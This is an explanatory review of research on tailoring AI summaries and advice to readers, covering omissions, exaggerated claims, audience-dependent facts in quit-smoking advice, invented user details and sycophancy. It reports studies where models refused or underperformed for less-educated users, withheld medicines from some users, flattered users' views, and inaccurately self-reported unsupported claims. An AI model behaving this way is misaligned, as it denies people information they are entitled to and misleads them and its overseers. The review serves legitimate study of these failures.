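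Some of these drops were probably bad luck, since the five had averaged 11 out of 12 on the expert summaries and had little room to improve. But the second case points to a weakness of tailoring a summary to a reader's questions. People who are new to a subject often don't know what to ask, so a summary that follows their questions too closely may neglect the main result. An expert writing for everyone has to decide what matters most without being distracted by one reader's questions.

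### What a reader profile does to accuracy

In a separate experiment, Chan and colleagues compared ways of telling a model about the reader. They used five models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, the medical model MedGemma, and two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 4B. The researchers scored the summaries automatically, using information the 50 participants had given earlier, and no participants read these summaries.

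One method put a structured profile in the prompt, listing the participant's survey answers on matters such as education, income, trusted sources and familiar health topics. Another used a backstory, a short first-person passage that GPT-5.2 wrote from the same answers as if the participant were describing themselves. The retrieval method added records of one or two similar abstracts that the participant had already read, with the terms they had wanted explained or the questions they had asked. A variant used records from participants with similar profiles. Every prompt told the model to be a science communicator writing for the participant, so the model did not play the participant even when given the backstory.

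Before reading each expert summary, participants marked the terms for which they wanted a definition, background or an example. The writing model didn't see these requests, so the share it met measures how well it anticipated readers' needs. GPT-5.2 met 32.9% of the requests when given no profile and 55.4% when given a structured one.

Part of this increase may not come from tailoring to the reader. The prompt without a profile required the model to be concise and use only the content of the abstract, and abstracts rarely define their terms. The prompt with a profile dropped the restriction to the abstract and included language about explaining technical terms. A prompt with instructions to explain terms but no information about the reader might have met many of the same requests. So might a profile of somebody else, which Munduku used as a control.

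To measure accuracy, Chan and colleagues had one model split each summary into individual claims and sort them into restatements of the abstract and additions to it. GPT-5.2 then compared each restatement with the abstract and gave it 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and 0 for none. The faithfulness score is the average of these points. For GPT-5.2's own summaries, it fell from 0.976 without a profile to 0.952 with a structured profile and 0.923 with a backstory.

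The shortfall from a perfect score doubled from 2.4% to 4.8% with the structured profile and more than tripled to 7.7% with the backstory, although these scores all look high. A shortfall of 4.8% could mean that 48 in every 1,000 restatements had no support, or that 96 had partial support. The average can't distinguish between these possibilities, which differ greatly in seriousness.

The lack of an instruction to use only the abstract doesn't fully explain the drop, because GPT-5.2 still scored about 0.95 with the retrieval prompts, which told the model not to invent unsupported claims. Those prompts also encouraged definitions and background where helpful, and a model that explains more has more chances to depart from the source.

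The faithfulness score may also miss some distortions. Under the sorting instructions, a claim counts as an addition if its wording is stronger than the abstract's. If a summary of the invented drug trial said "this drug prevents falls" when the source said only that fewer people fell in one trial, the sorting model could class the claim as an addition, and the exaggeration would not affect the score.

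Additions instead count towards a factuality score. For each one, the researchers retrieved five passages from PubMed, a database of medical research, and GPT-5.2 judged whether they supported the claim. Factuality for GPT-5.2's summaries fell from 0.642 without a profile to 0.509 with a structured one. A low score may mean only that the five passages lacked the evidence, not that the additions were false. For example, if a summary explains that a placebo is a dummy pill, the search might return five trials that used placebos without defining them, and the claim would fail. Even without a profile, no model scored above 0.671.

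The same trade-off appeared in all five models. Each cell in this table gives the score without a profile, then with a structured profile, then with a backstory.

| Model | Requests met | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.230 / 0.305 / 0.318 | 0.952 / 0.940 / 0.918 | 0.671 / 0.515 / 0.582 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.329 / 0.554 / 0.525 | 0.976 / 0.952 / 0.923 | 0.642 / 0.509 / 0.488 |
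| MedGemma 27B | 0.238 / 0.380 / 0.440 | 0.964 / 0.935 / 0.923 | 0.606 / 0.505 / 0.589 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.217 / 0.245 / 0.287 | 0.943 / 0.938 / 0.930 | 0.628 / 0.550 / 0.530 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.337 / 0.381 / 0.383 | 0.919 / 0.865 / 0.864 | 0.596 / 0.456 / 0.534 |

Every model met more requests but became less faithful when it had information about the reader. Some models gained much more relative to what they lost than others did. GPT-5.2 with a structured profile met 22.5 percentage points more requests but lost 2.4 points in faithfulness, while Qwen3 gained 4.4 points and lost 5.4. A backstory lowered faithfulness more than a structured profile did in all five models, though the difference was negligible for Qwen3. Factuality was higher with a backstory than with a structured profile in three models and lower in two.

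Summaries written with retrieval mostly met fewer requests than those written with a structured profile, and they were not consistently more faithful. Retrieval worked badly with one small model, Mistral, whose faithfulness fell to 0.575 when it received the records of two similar participants. It then met only 11% of requests, half as many as with no information about the reader. The prompt contained several people's profiles and two abstracts besides the one to summarise, and a model that small may have confused them.

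Personal information can also mislead models when there is no source to summarise. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had larger models teach facts to small models that simulated users. The small models scored 10.5% lower on average when the teacher drew on a user's chat history.

Chan and colleagues also checked whether the summaries introduced or strengthened stereotypes or other prejudiced framings of a group. With backstories, GPT-5.2 flagged 6.5% of Qwen3's summaries, 1.0% of Mistral's and 0.7% of MedGemma's. With structured profiles, it flagged 1.5% of Mistral's and none from the other models. Retrieval produced almost no cases, and summaries by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 had none under any method. Qwen3's backstories contained the same survey answers as its structured profiles, so the way a prompt describes a reader may matter as well as the facts it gives.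 The exact rates are not very reliable, because GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority of the medical annotators on only 60% of the summaries they checked.

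## What is lost when one story is rewritten for several audiences?

Chan and colleagues' faithfulness scores are averages, so they don't show which facts changed when a model had information about the reader, or whether two readers of the same source would end up believing different things. Finding that out requires comparing several versions of one text fact by fact.

### Kinds of change

*Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) divides the errors in simplified texts into deletions, which leave out information from the source; insertions, which add information the source doesn't contain; and substitutions, which change the meaning of information in the source. Shifts in scope and certainty are easier to overlook, because the new sentence can stay very close to the original. The table gives an example of each from the invented drug trial. For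 the last row, suppose that the report ended with a cautious conclusion.

| Change | Trial report | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The researchers excluded people with kidney disease. | (No mention of kidney disease) |
| Insertion | 15% of the drug group had a fall, compared with 20% on placebo. | The drug strengthens the leg muscles, so fewer people fall. |
| Substitution | 15% of the drug group had a fall. | The drug cut falls by 15%. |
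| Shift in scope | Fewer adults aged 40 to 65 had a fall on the drug. | People who take the drug are less likely to fall. |
| Shift in certainty | The drug may reduce falls. | The drug reduces falls. |

These kinds overlap. Dropping the words "aged 40 to 65" is a deletion that also broadens the claim. The example summary for the patient did this by giving the results "out of 100 people" without their ages. The omission did no harm because that patient was 58, but an 80-year-old reader would have been misled about whom the trial covered.

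Since every summary leaves things out, counting deletions is of little use until someone has decided which facts readers can't do without.

### What journalists would let a model change

News organisations often adapt one story for several audiences. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 media professionals, ten in Germany, four in China and two in Malaysia. One journalist had covered research on music and recovery from surgery, using Taylor Swift as the example for younger listeners and Metallica for older ones.

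The interviewees were willing to let a model change a story's language, length, format and tone, but they wanted to keep authority over its facts, their interpretation and the story's stance. An editor at a commercial news organisation feared that a model might produce "a complete turnaround of the arguments". The interviewees agreed less about who should decide which stories reach which readers, partly because publishers and platforms often control that.

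Form and meaning are hard to separate in practice. One interviewee said that shortening a report for social media can remove context or add the adapter's own interpretation. Another compared "they opened their shops again" with "they could open their shops again". The second version suggests that something had kept the shops closed, but an editor might see "could" as a matter of style.

Checking the versions is also difficult. An interviewee who makes ten short versions of a master article checks them for factual accuracy, but this doesn't catch omissions. A manager at a broadcaster said that nobody could read a thousand versions.

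Most of the interviewees' comments on AI-written versions for different audiences were about what might happen, and some were responses to a hypothetical tool. The interviews therefore show what journalists want to control, but not how models change a story.

### Twelve stories, five audiences

To test that, Yu and colleagues took 12 published articles, two national and two local from each of Germany, Australia and China. Four models rewrote each article in its original language for five audiences: people aged 16 to 24 who get their news from social media, radio listeners aged 65 and over, intermediate learners of the language, people in a small town, and specialists in the subject. Each version had to be 120 to 180 words long, or 250 to 350 characters in Chinese.

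Each model received two prompts. The first was only an instruction to adapt the story for the audience. The second added an instruction to change only the form, defined as length, wording, tone, examples and order. It prohibited changes to the facts, who said what, how certain statements were, who was responsible for what, and the balance between positions. One version for each combination gave 12 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 480 versions.

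Another language model scored the deletions in each version from 0 to 2, where 2 meant they changed the story's main idea. No version scored 2, and people who checked 40 versions agreed with the model every time. The model also scored insertions and substitutions, but Yu and colleagues don't report those results, so the experiment doesn't show how often the versions added or altered information.

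The versions lost important details. Claude Opus 5.5 split the 12 articles into 342 units of information. A researcher marked 31 of them, two to four per article, as essential to understanding the report, and finalised the list with a journalist. An essential unit could be a central claim, an important number, a qualification or an opposing position. A small model trained to detect whether one statement follows from another then checked which units each version still contained. Its results matched human judgments in 91.3% of the 103 cases the researchers reviewed.

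| Model | Essential units kept, simple prompt | Essential units kept, form-only prompt | Average of both | Mean Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.2% | 82.1% | 77.6% | 0.240 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 77.8% | 82.8% | 80.3% | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.6% | 79.9% | 76.7% | 0.241 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 70.8% | 0.292 |

Averaged over both prompts, the models kept between 70.8% and 80.3% of the essential units. Telling them to change only the form raised the share kept by 2.8 to 8.9 percentage points. With 31 units and five audiences, each model could keep up to 155 units per prompt, so Qwen gained about four units and GPT-6 Luna about 14. Yu and colleagues give no margins of error, and a gain of four could easily be chance, although all four models improved.

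The form-only prompt was also a weak test of whether instructions can prevent omissions. It prohibited the models from changing the facts but didn't require them to include every fact, and it explicitly allowed them to change the length. A model could reasonably have taken this as permission to leave facts out.

The Jaccard distance in the last column measures how much two versions differ in the essential units they keep:

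D(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of essential units in the two versions, |A ∩ B| is the number of units in both, and |A ∪ B| is the number in at least one. The distance is 0 if the versions keep the same units and 1 if they have none in common.

Suppose the drug trial has four essential units: the result on falls, the dizziness, the exclusion of people with kidney disease, and the maker's funding. The patient's summary includes the first three, and the budget officer's includes the falls, the dizziness and the funding. Two units are in both summaries and four are in at least one, so the distance between the summaries is 1 − 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The nurse's summary includes the same three units as the patient's, so the distance between those two is 0.

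Each of the three summaries keeps 75% of the units. They would also keep 75% if they all left out the kidney disease, but then every distance would be 0. The share of units kept measures how much each reader misses, but the distance is needed to tell whether different readers miss different things.

Across 960 pairs of versions, the average distance ranged from 0.212 for DeepSeek to 0.292 for Qwen. This means roughly a quarter of the essential units that appeared in at least one version of a pair were missing from the other.

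One German article reported on a plan to turn vacant buildings into affordable housing. DeepSeek's version for intermediate learners of German included the detail that safety requirements would stay in force. Its version for young readers gave the plan's aims but left this detail out, so a young reader could have wondered whether the new homes would be safe, or assumed that the government was relaxing the rules to save money.

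### Tailoring, length or chance?

Yu and colleagues conclude that the audience description influenced which information the models kept. Their experiment can't establish this, because each model wrote only one version for each article, audience and prompt. If DeepSeek had written for young readers a second time, it might have included the safety requirement.

A model's summaries can vary a good deal even when the prompt stays the same. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model summarise one news article 100 times with the same prompt and settings. Scores for how closely each summary matched the meaning of a reference summary ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The test covered only one article, and the scores don't show which facts appeared or disappeared.

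*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tracked which facts 13 models included when they summarised each text five times at each of several lengths. Among repeated summaries by the same model, agreement on which claims to include was about 0.80 for clinical trial abstracts and about 0.75 for other kinds of text, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two versions will therefore often contain somewhat different facts even when the audience stays the same.

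Those models are from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones also vary, at least on a harder task. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the main themes in the same 1,000 pieces of customer feedback. On average, about a quarter of the themes in any two answers matched. Choosing themes from 1,000 pieces of feedback leaves much more room for variation than summarising one article, so this figure can't be used to estimate how much news summaries vary.

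A rough calculation gives the distance that chance alone could produce. Suppose a model ignores the audience and keeps each essential unit with probability p, independently in every version. A unit is then in both versions with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p², so the expected distance is 1 − p ÷ (2 − p). Gemini kept 76.7% of the units, which gives an expected distance of 0.38, compared with a measured distance of 0.24.

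For all four models, the measured distance was about two-thirds of the value expected from random omission, so the facts given to different audiences were more alike than chance would produce. This is presumably because the models gave priority to some facts whoever the reader was. The audience may still have had some effect, but an average distance of 0.2 to 0.3 isn't evidence of one. Mistakes by the checking model could also make two versions look different when they contained the same facts.

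If readers' needs explained the differences between versions, the same pair of audiences should get the most different versions from every model. Intermediate learners and specialists seem the most likely pair, and their versions did differ most for Gemini (a distance of 0.323). But the versions for older listeners and intermediate learners differed most for GPT-6 Luna (0.326) and least for DeepSeek (0.163). Each figure is an average over only 24 pairs of short texts, so large differences between models are unsurprising.

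The word limit could explain much of the loss. The articles contained more than 28 units of information on average, and a text of 120 to 180 words can't hold them all. It could hold the two to four that the researcher and the journalist had chosen as essential, but the models weren't given those choices.

Untailored summaries lose information too. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o kept about 81% of the claims the researchers tracked when it shortened trial abstracts, which averaged 290 words, to 200 words. Llama 3.1 kept 71%. Summaries of 10 words usually still covered the focus of the study and the condition it treated, but the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

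Yu and colleagues had no version for a general audience to compare with the tailored ones, so a loss of 20% to 30% may be normal for any summary of this length. A better experiment would have each model write several versions for each audience and several for a general reader, at more than one length. If tailoring affects the content, versions for different audiences should differ more than repeated versions for the same audience.

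A reader who never learns about the safety requirement is equally uninformed whatever caused the omission, but the cause affects how to prevent it. Allowing more words would help if the word limit is to blame, and describing the reader differently would help if tailoring is. Checking every version against a factual floor, a fixed set of facts that all readers should get, could catch the omission in either case.

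### Broader and more certain claims

Checking which facts survive a rewrite can miss facts that were exaggerated. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such exaggeration in 4,900 research summaries written by ten models. None of their prompts described a reader or gave the model a role, so their results show how models exaggerate without tailoring.

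They counted three ways of broadening a result. A summary of the drug trial could replace the percentages of people who fell with a claim about a whole category of people ("people on the drug fall less often"). It could put the result in the present tense instead of the past, which suggests that it holds beyond the trial. Or it could turn the result into advice, such as "doctors should offer the drug to people at risk of falling".

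One source reported that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary described the patients correctly, but it left out the 26-week limit and the comparison with a placebo, and it made a general claim about safety.

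Peters and Chin-Yee found at least one broad claim of these kinds in 20 of 100 abstracts from medical journals. When they simply asked models for a summary, they found such claims in 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries, 46 of DeepSeek's, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of Llama 3.3's. They also compared models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

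Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies often led to more summaries with broad claims. The number rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, although it fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These counts rely heavily on grammar. One source stated that, among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated", which counted as broadening even though the summary named the same group of people. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording, so the counts include some harmless changes along with serious ones. The counts also come from models released by early 2025.

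A newer experiment compares rewriting for an audience with paraphrasing, though it measures certainty instead of scope. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and also rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*. The models also paraphrased sentences from radiology reports and rewrote them for a patient without medical training. Another model then judged whether each version expressed more or less certainty than the original.

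Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 51% of the scientific sentences on average, and rewriting them as news changed 64%. For the radiology sentences, paraphrasing changed 30% and simplifying for patients changed 21%. Much of the distortion therefore occurred even without a particular audience. Writing for an audience increased it in the scientific sentences but reduced it in the radiology sentences, so the type of text may matter more than the reader. Some models copied the style of science journalism and wrote that scientists had "discovered" something that the source expressed more cautiously.

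Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. A radiology report named a lung disease as one possible explanation for what the scan showed, but a model's paraphrase gave it as the cause.

Larger models didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the news sentences, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its smallest version. Telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the average share of news sentences changed in this way from 64% to 42%. The exact rates are uncertain because people agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain.

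How much a broad claim misleads also depends on who reads it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) presented research conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees. Laypeople thought such unqualified claims applied to more people, and found them more credible, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings than the laypeople. A researcher who reads that a drug "reduces falls" may assume the claim covers only people like those in the trial, but a patient may not. A qualifier such as "aged 40 to 65" therefore matters more in a summary for patients than in one for researchers.

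## Why do different readers get different facts?

Yu and colleagues' news test couldn't separate the effect of the audience from chance, because each model wrote only one version for each audience. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) put every question to each model five times. They asked six models for advice on giving up smoking and changed only how the person asking introduced themselves. The models had no source to summarise and no instruction to tailor their answers, but the facts they gave still depended heavily on who seemed to be asking.

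### Twelve smokers, four questions

The researchers wrote twelve introductions, one for each combination of four ages (16, 21, 40 and 68) and three levels of knowledge (novice, informed and expert). The 16-year-old novice had started with vaping and now smoked cigarettes too, while the 40-year-old novice was an office manager who had smoked a pack a day for 15 years. The experts included a 40-year-old lung specialist and a 68-year-old retired pharmacist, both smokers. Each person asked how to quit in general, with gummies, with a necklace (neither is an approved method), and while pregnant.

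Yousefi and colleagues asked each question five times, which gave 1,440 answers, then collected another 1,440 with an extra instruction. A program searched each answer for words indicating seven kinds of fact: nicotine replacement such as patches and gum, prescription medicines, behavioural therapy, withdrawal symptoms, health risks, telephone quit lines, and stopping all at once ("cold turkey").

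Without the extra instruction, all six models named prescription medicines least often to teenagers. The gap between teenagers and the age group with the highest rate ranged from 32 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 67 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 named the medicines in 13 of its 60 answers to teenagers, compared with 53 of 60 for both 40-year-olds and 68-year-olds. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

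Part of the gap is medically justified, because the US regulator, the FDA, has not approved these medicines for adolescents who want to quit. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises doctors, doesn't recommend them for adolescents either, but only because it found too little evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms. Yousefi and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which one of the medicines, varenicline, combined with counselling, helped people aged 16 to 25 stop vaping. They argue that an answer can name a medicine and explain why it isn't the first choice for a 16-year-old. The counts don't show how often a model did this, because the program counted every answer that named a medicine, whether it recommended the medicine or warned against it.

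The difference between novices and experts can't be justified this way, since the same guidance applies to a pharmacist and a postal worker. Five of the six models gave experts fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices an average of 4.17 of the seven facts and experts 2.74. Claude Haiku gave novices 4.42 and experts 3.44, and the gaps in Grok 4.3 and the two Gemini models were between 0.3 and 0.6. GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more. Judging from Sonnet's overall average, it gave informed smokers about four facts, nearly as many as novices, so most of the drop came when the smoker claimed to be an expert.

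Sonnet's answers to experts were no shorter than those to novices, so other material had replaced the missing facts. When the lung specialist asked how to quit, Sonnet discussed the shame that healthcare workers who smoke often feel, and included only two of the seven facts, one of them the prescription medicines. A lung specialist may well find this more useful than a list of familiar treatments, and Kalyuga's experiments on teaching would support leaving out explanations that an expert doesn't need. But Yousefi and colleagues point out that a specialist can know that varenicline exists without ever having considered taking it.

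Another problem was that all six models used phrases such as "talk to your doctor" more often with novices than with experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69% of its answers to novices and 26% of its answers to experts.

The introductions differed in smoking history as well as age and knowledge. The teenage novice had only recently started smoking cigarettes, while the retired postal worker had smoked for most of their life. GPT-5.5 also named the medicines less often to the 21-year-old novice, an adult who had picked up smoking at parties. This suggests that the model responded to how long or how heavily people had smoked as well as to their age. Yousefi and colleagues therefore report differences between twelve scenarios and don't claim to have isolated the effect of age or expertise. They also didn't collect answers to the questions without introductions, so the audit can't show whether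 teenagers heard about the medicines less often than an anonymous user would.

### Adding a factual floor

For the other 1,440 answers, the researchers added a system prompt, an instruction that a chatbot's operator places ahead of the user's message. The prompt set a minimum set of medical facts to include when relevant, but left the model free to adapt its tone, vocabulary and examples.

The prompt required the models to name the approved forms of nicotine replacement, give both the generic and brand names of the prescription medicines, and mention withdrawal symptoms, behavioural support and health risks. The models were not allowed to leave out medicines because a user seemed young, send users to an authority figure instead of answering, or shorten an answer because the user seemed young or inexpert. The exception was pregnancy, for which the models had to advise seeing a healthcare provider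 and not recommend medicines or nicotine replacement.

Each cell in this table gives the result without the prompt, then with it. The gap is the difference in percentage points between the age groups that heard about the medicines most and least often. The last column leaves out the pregnancy question.

| Model | Medicines named to teenagers | Gap between age groups | Facts per answer, out of 7 |
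|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% / 100% | 32 / 7 | 4.10 / 4.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% / 97% | 48 / 2 | 3.71 / 5.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% / 93% | 43 / 2 | 5.01 / 5.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% / 87% | 60 / 10 | 4.41 / 5.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% / 83% | 67 / 5 | 4.86 / 6.05 |
| Grok 4.3 | 55% / 75% | 45 / 10 | 6.14 / 5.53 |

The prompt narrowed the gap by 25 to 62 points, and teenagers were no longer always the lowest group. For example, Claude Haiku named the medicines in every answer to a teenager but in 93% of its answers to retired people. The prompt was less effective on the gap between novices and experts, which narrowed in three of the five models that had one.

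The average number of facts rose clearly in four models. In Grok it fell by 0.61, mostly because mentions of cold turkey dropped from 56% to 4%. Yousefi and colleagues count that as a success, since the prompt discouraged methods without good evidence. But Grok also mentioned health risks less often (63% of the time, down from 83%), although the prompt required them. Its answers had shrunk from 622 words to 296, and the researchers think it cut too much. Shorter answers don't have to contain fewer facts, though. Gemini Flash's answers shrank from 1,117 words to 456, and their average number of facts hardly changed.

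Grok's figure for medicines looks worse than it is because the first two columns of results include answers to the pregnancy question, which all twelve people asked, including the 68-year-olds. With the prompt, Grok named the medicines in only 12% of its answers about pregnancy, down from 90%. The published rates imply that it named them in nearly all its other answers. The other five models kept naming the medicines in answers about pregnancy but warned against taking them. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found no answer that recommended a prescription medicine during pregnancy.

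The higher fact counts are weak evidence of better advice, because the prompt listed five of the seven facts that the program counted. They do show that most models will follow such a list, which is useful to an operator who knows what belongs on it. But this list was too uniform, because it led models to name the medicines as often to a 16-year-old as to an adult. Yousefi and colleagues conclude that a floor should require the same facts only for people covered by the same medical guidance.

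A floor can reduce these differences even if no one knows what causes them. The audit couldn't identify the cause because all six models are commercial systems whose workings the researchers couldn't inspect. Other experiments support three possible explanations, though most of those experiments tested advice or short answers rather than summaries.

### Assuming what the reader knows or wants

Yousefi and colleagues suggest that a model treats a claim of expertise as a sign that the person already knows the basics. Sonnet's answer to the lung specialist fits this explanation, but they didn't test it. A test would need introductions that differ only in expertise, with the same job and smoking history.

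Models can also underestimate what a person knows. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short biographies of users before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered fewer of the misconception questions correctly when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker. Accuracy fell most when both were true. On the science questions, the drops were smaller, and clearest for Claude.

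The correct option was the same for everyone, so simpler language can't explain these results. Lack of knowledge can't explain all of them either, because the models answered some of the same questions correctly for other users. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it told the user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

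The biographies in these tests were mostly caricatures written by a language model, and real users rarely introduce themselves that way. The models tested were also much less capable than current ones. In the smoking audit, which used newer models, novices usually got more facts than experts. But the audit counted topics and didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show that the older problem has gone away.

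A model may also make assumptions about what a person wants. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested this with 100 requests for advice and 50 invented users. They pooled the suggestions that models made to all the users, about 20 per request, and marked which would be useful to each user. Then they measured how many of the useful ones a model offered when it had that user's profile, extracts from earlier conversations, or both.

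Across 13 models, measures of how varied the suggestions were worsened by an average of 41.7% when the model had information about the user. Tailoring is meant to narrow the suggestions somewhat, so the researchers scored useful suggestions separately from the full pool. But a person can still lose a good option because it doesn't match their profile. Similarly, a summary might leave out the drug trial's funding because the reader is a nurse, even though this nurse helps choose which drugs the clinic buys.

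Following a user's stated preference can also cause errors. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, found that when a user prefers concise answers, a model may skip reasoning steps it needs for a difficult question and get the answer wrong.

### Inventing facts about the reader

A reader profile is always incomplete, and a model may fill the gaps by inventing facts about the reader, then choose or frame content to suit those facts. This is called profile hallucination. If a prompt says only that the reader is a nurse, the model might assume a hospital nurse who looks after patients in their eighties and devote most of the summary to the trial's age limits. A nurse in a clinic for middle-aged patients would then get less about the dizziness, which is what they need to ask about.

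In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss 120b explain why a system had recommended a film to a particular user. Some prompts included films the user had watched or the system's actual reason for its choice. When the prompt contained nothing about the user's tastes, the model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. Two other models, Cogito and Gemma, did the same.

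The task made this behaviour likely, because no model could truthfully explain a personal recommendation without information about the person or the system. But readers liked the results. In a study with 216 people, the highest-rated explanations came from a prompt that described the user only as someone who occasionally watches films and asked the model to make the system more transparent. They averaged 3.63 out of 5, compared with 3.12 for explanations based only on the system's actual reason.

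Length may explain some of that preference, since people generally rated longer explanations higher and the ones based on the actual reason averaged one sentence. The participants were also judging recommendations meant for someone else, and people would be more likely to notice a false statement about their own viewing. They would be less likely to notice profile hallucination in a summary, because the model can leave something out based on an invented fact about the reader and never mention that fact.

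Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often models make unsupported claims about users in *The Personalization Mirage*. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the person's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted 143,616 claims from the results into four groups: claims that restated a given fact, followed from one by a single step of common sense, relied on a stereotype, or had no basis.

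The last two groups made up between 35% and 49% of each model's claims, averaging 41.6%. About three-quarters of those claims had no basis, and the rest were stereotypes, such as giving a software engineer a home with a "modern, functional design". A person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's decisions and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was supported.

The rate varied heavily by task, from 58% for describing a home to 48% for a letter of recommendation and 27% for choosing a gift. A model can't describe a stranger's home from three facts without making something up, so the average overstates how often it would do this when summarising a document. Choosing a gift is closer to summarising because the model can work from interests the person has mentioned, but more than a quarter of its claims were still unsupported. Profile hallucination also occurs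 in meeting summaries, and how often depends partly on whether the prompt tells the model to take the reader's role.

The researchers suggest three reasons for the unsupported claims: longer answers contain more claims but are based on the same three facts, models fill gaps with what is typical of a group, and some kinds of writing require details, such as achievements in a letter of recommendation. When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer about a person and give the evidence, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. The models could therefore separate evidence from guesswork fairly well when that was the task, so it may help to have a model list the information it has about the reader before it writes.

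Asking a model afterwards whether it made anything up is less reliable. Qwen3 8B marked 13% of its own claims as unsupported, while the judge marked 49%. Kimi K2.5 was too strict, marking 58% when the judge marked 43%. A low self-reported rate is therefore no reason to prefer one model over another, though most models could rank their own answers moderately well.

Guesses can also accumulate if an assistant stores them. In a small test with two invented users, GPT-5.5's notes contained an average of 125 inferred facts after eight rounds of conversation. Some growth was inevitable because the prompt required it to keep earlier entries, but it also kept entries that later messages contradicted. The notes still listed one user as an "urban professional" after the user described visiting a big city for the first time, for fun.

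### Leaning towards the reader's beliefs

Even a correct profile can distort an answer if it shows what the reader would like to hear. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. Most tests of it put the user's opinion in the question. A chat assistant that keeps notes can also take the opinion from an old conversation, and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) treats this as a separate problem. *PersistBench* (2026) defines this kind of sycophancy as a stored belief or trait influencing an answer that should be neutral and factual, which applies directly to summaries. If a user once wrote that drug companies can't be trusted, a model might open its summary of the falls trial with the funding and play down the result.

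Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations to test how much a model's knowledge of the user affects its answers. For two weeks, 38 American students sent their ordinary questions to a study chatbot, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, all of them cases where forum users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person was at all at fault.

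Without any information about the student, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time. Adding a profile condensed from the student's conversations raised this by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The full conversations raised the rate by only 12 points for Gemini, 2 for Claude and 4 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than what the model knew about the student.

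By contrast, Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 25 points with the student's own conversations, but also by 15 points with conversations that contained nothing about the student. Some of the apparent effect of personal information can therefore come from adding a lot of text to the prompt.

A second test is closer to summarising because the models had to choose content. The researchers asked two models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including immigration and taxes. Students rated how well each explanation matched their own political views. Giving the models a student's conversations made no significant difference to the match on average. But when a model could correctly infer the student's politics from them, the match rose by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. A model can produce this effect without saying anything false, by picking a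 policy the student will like.

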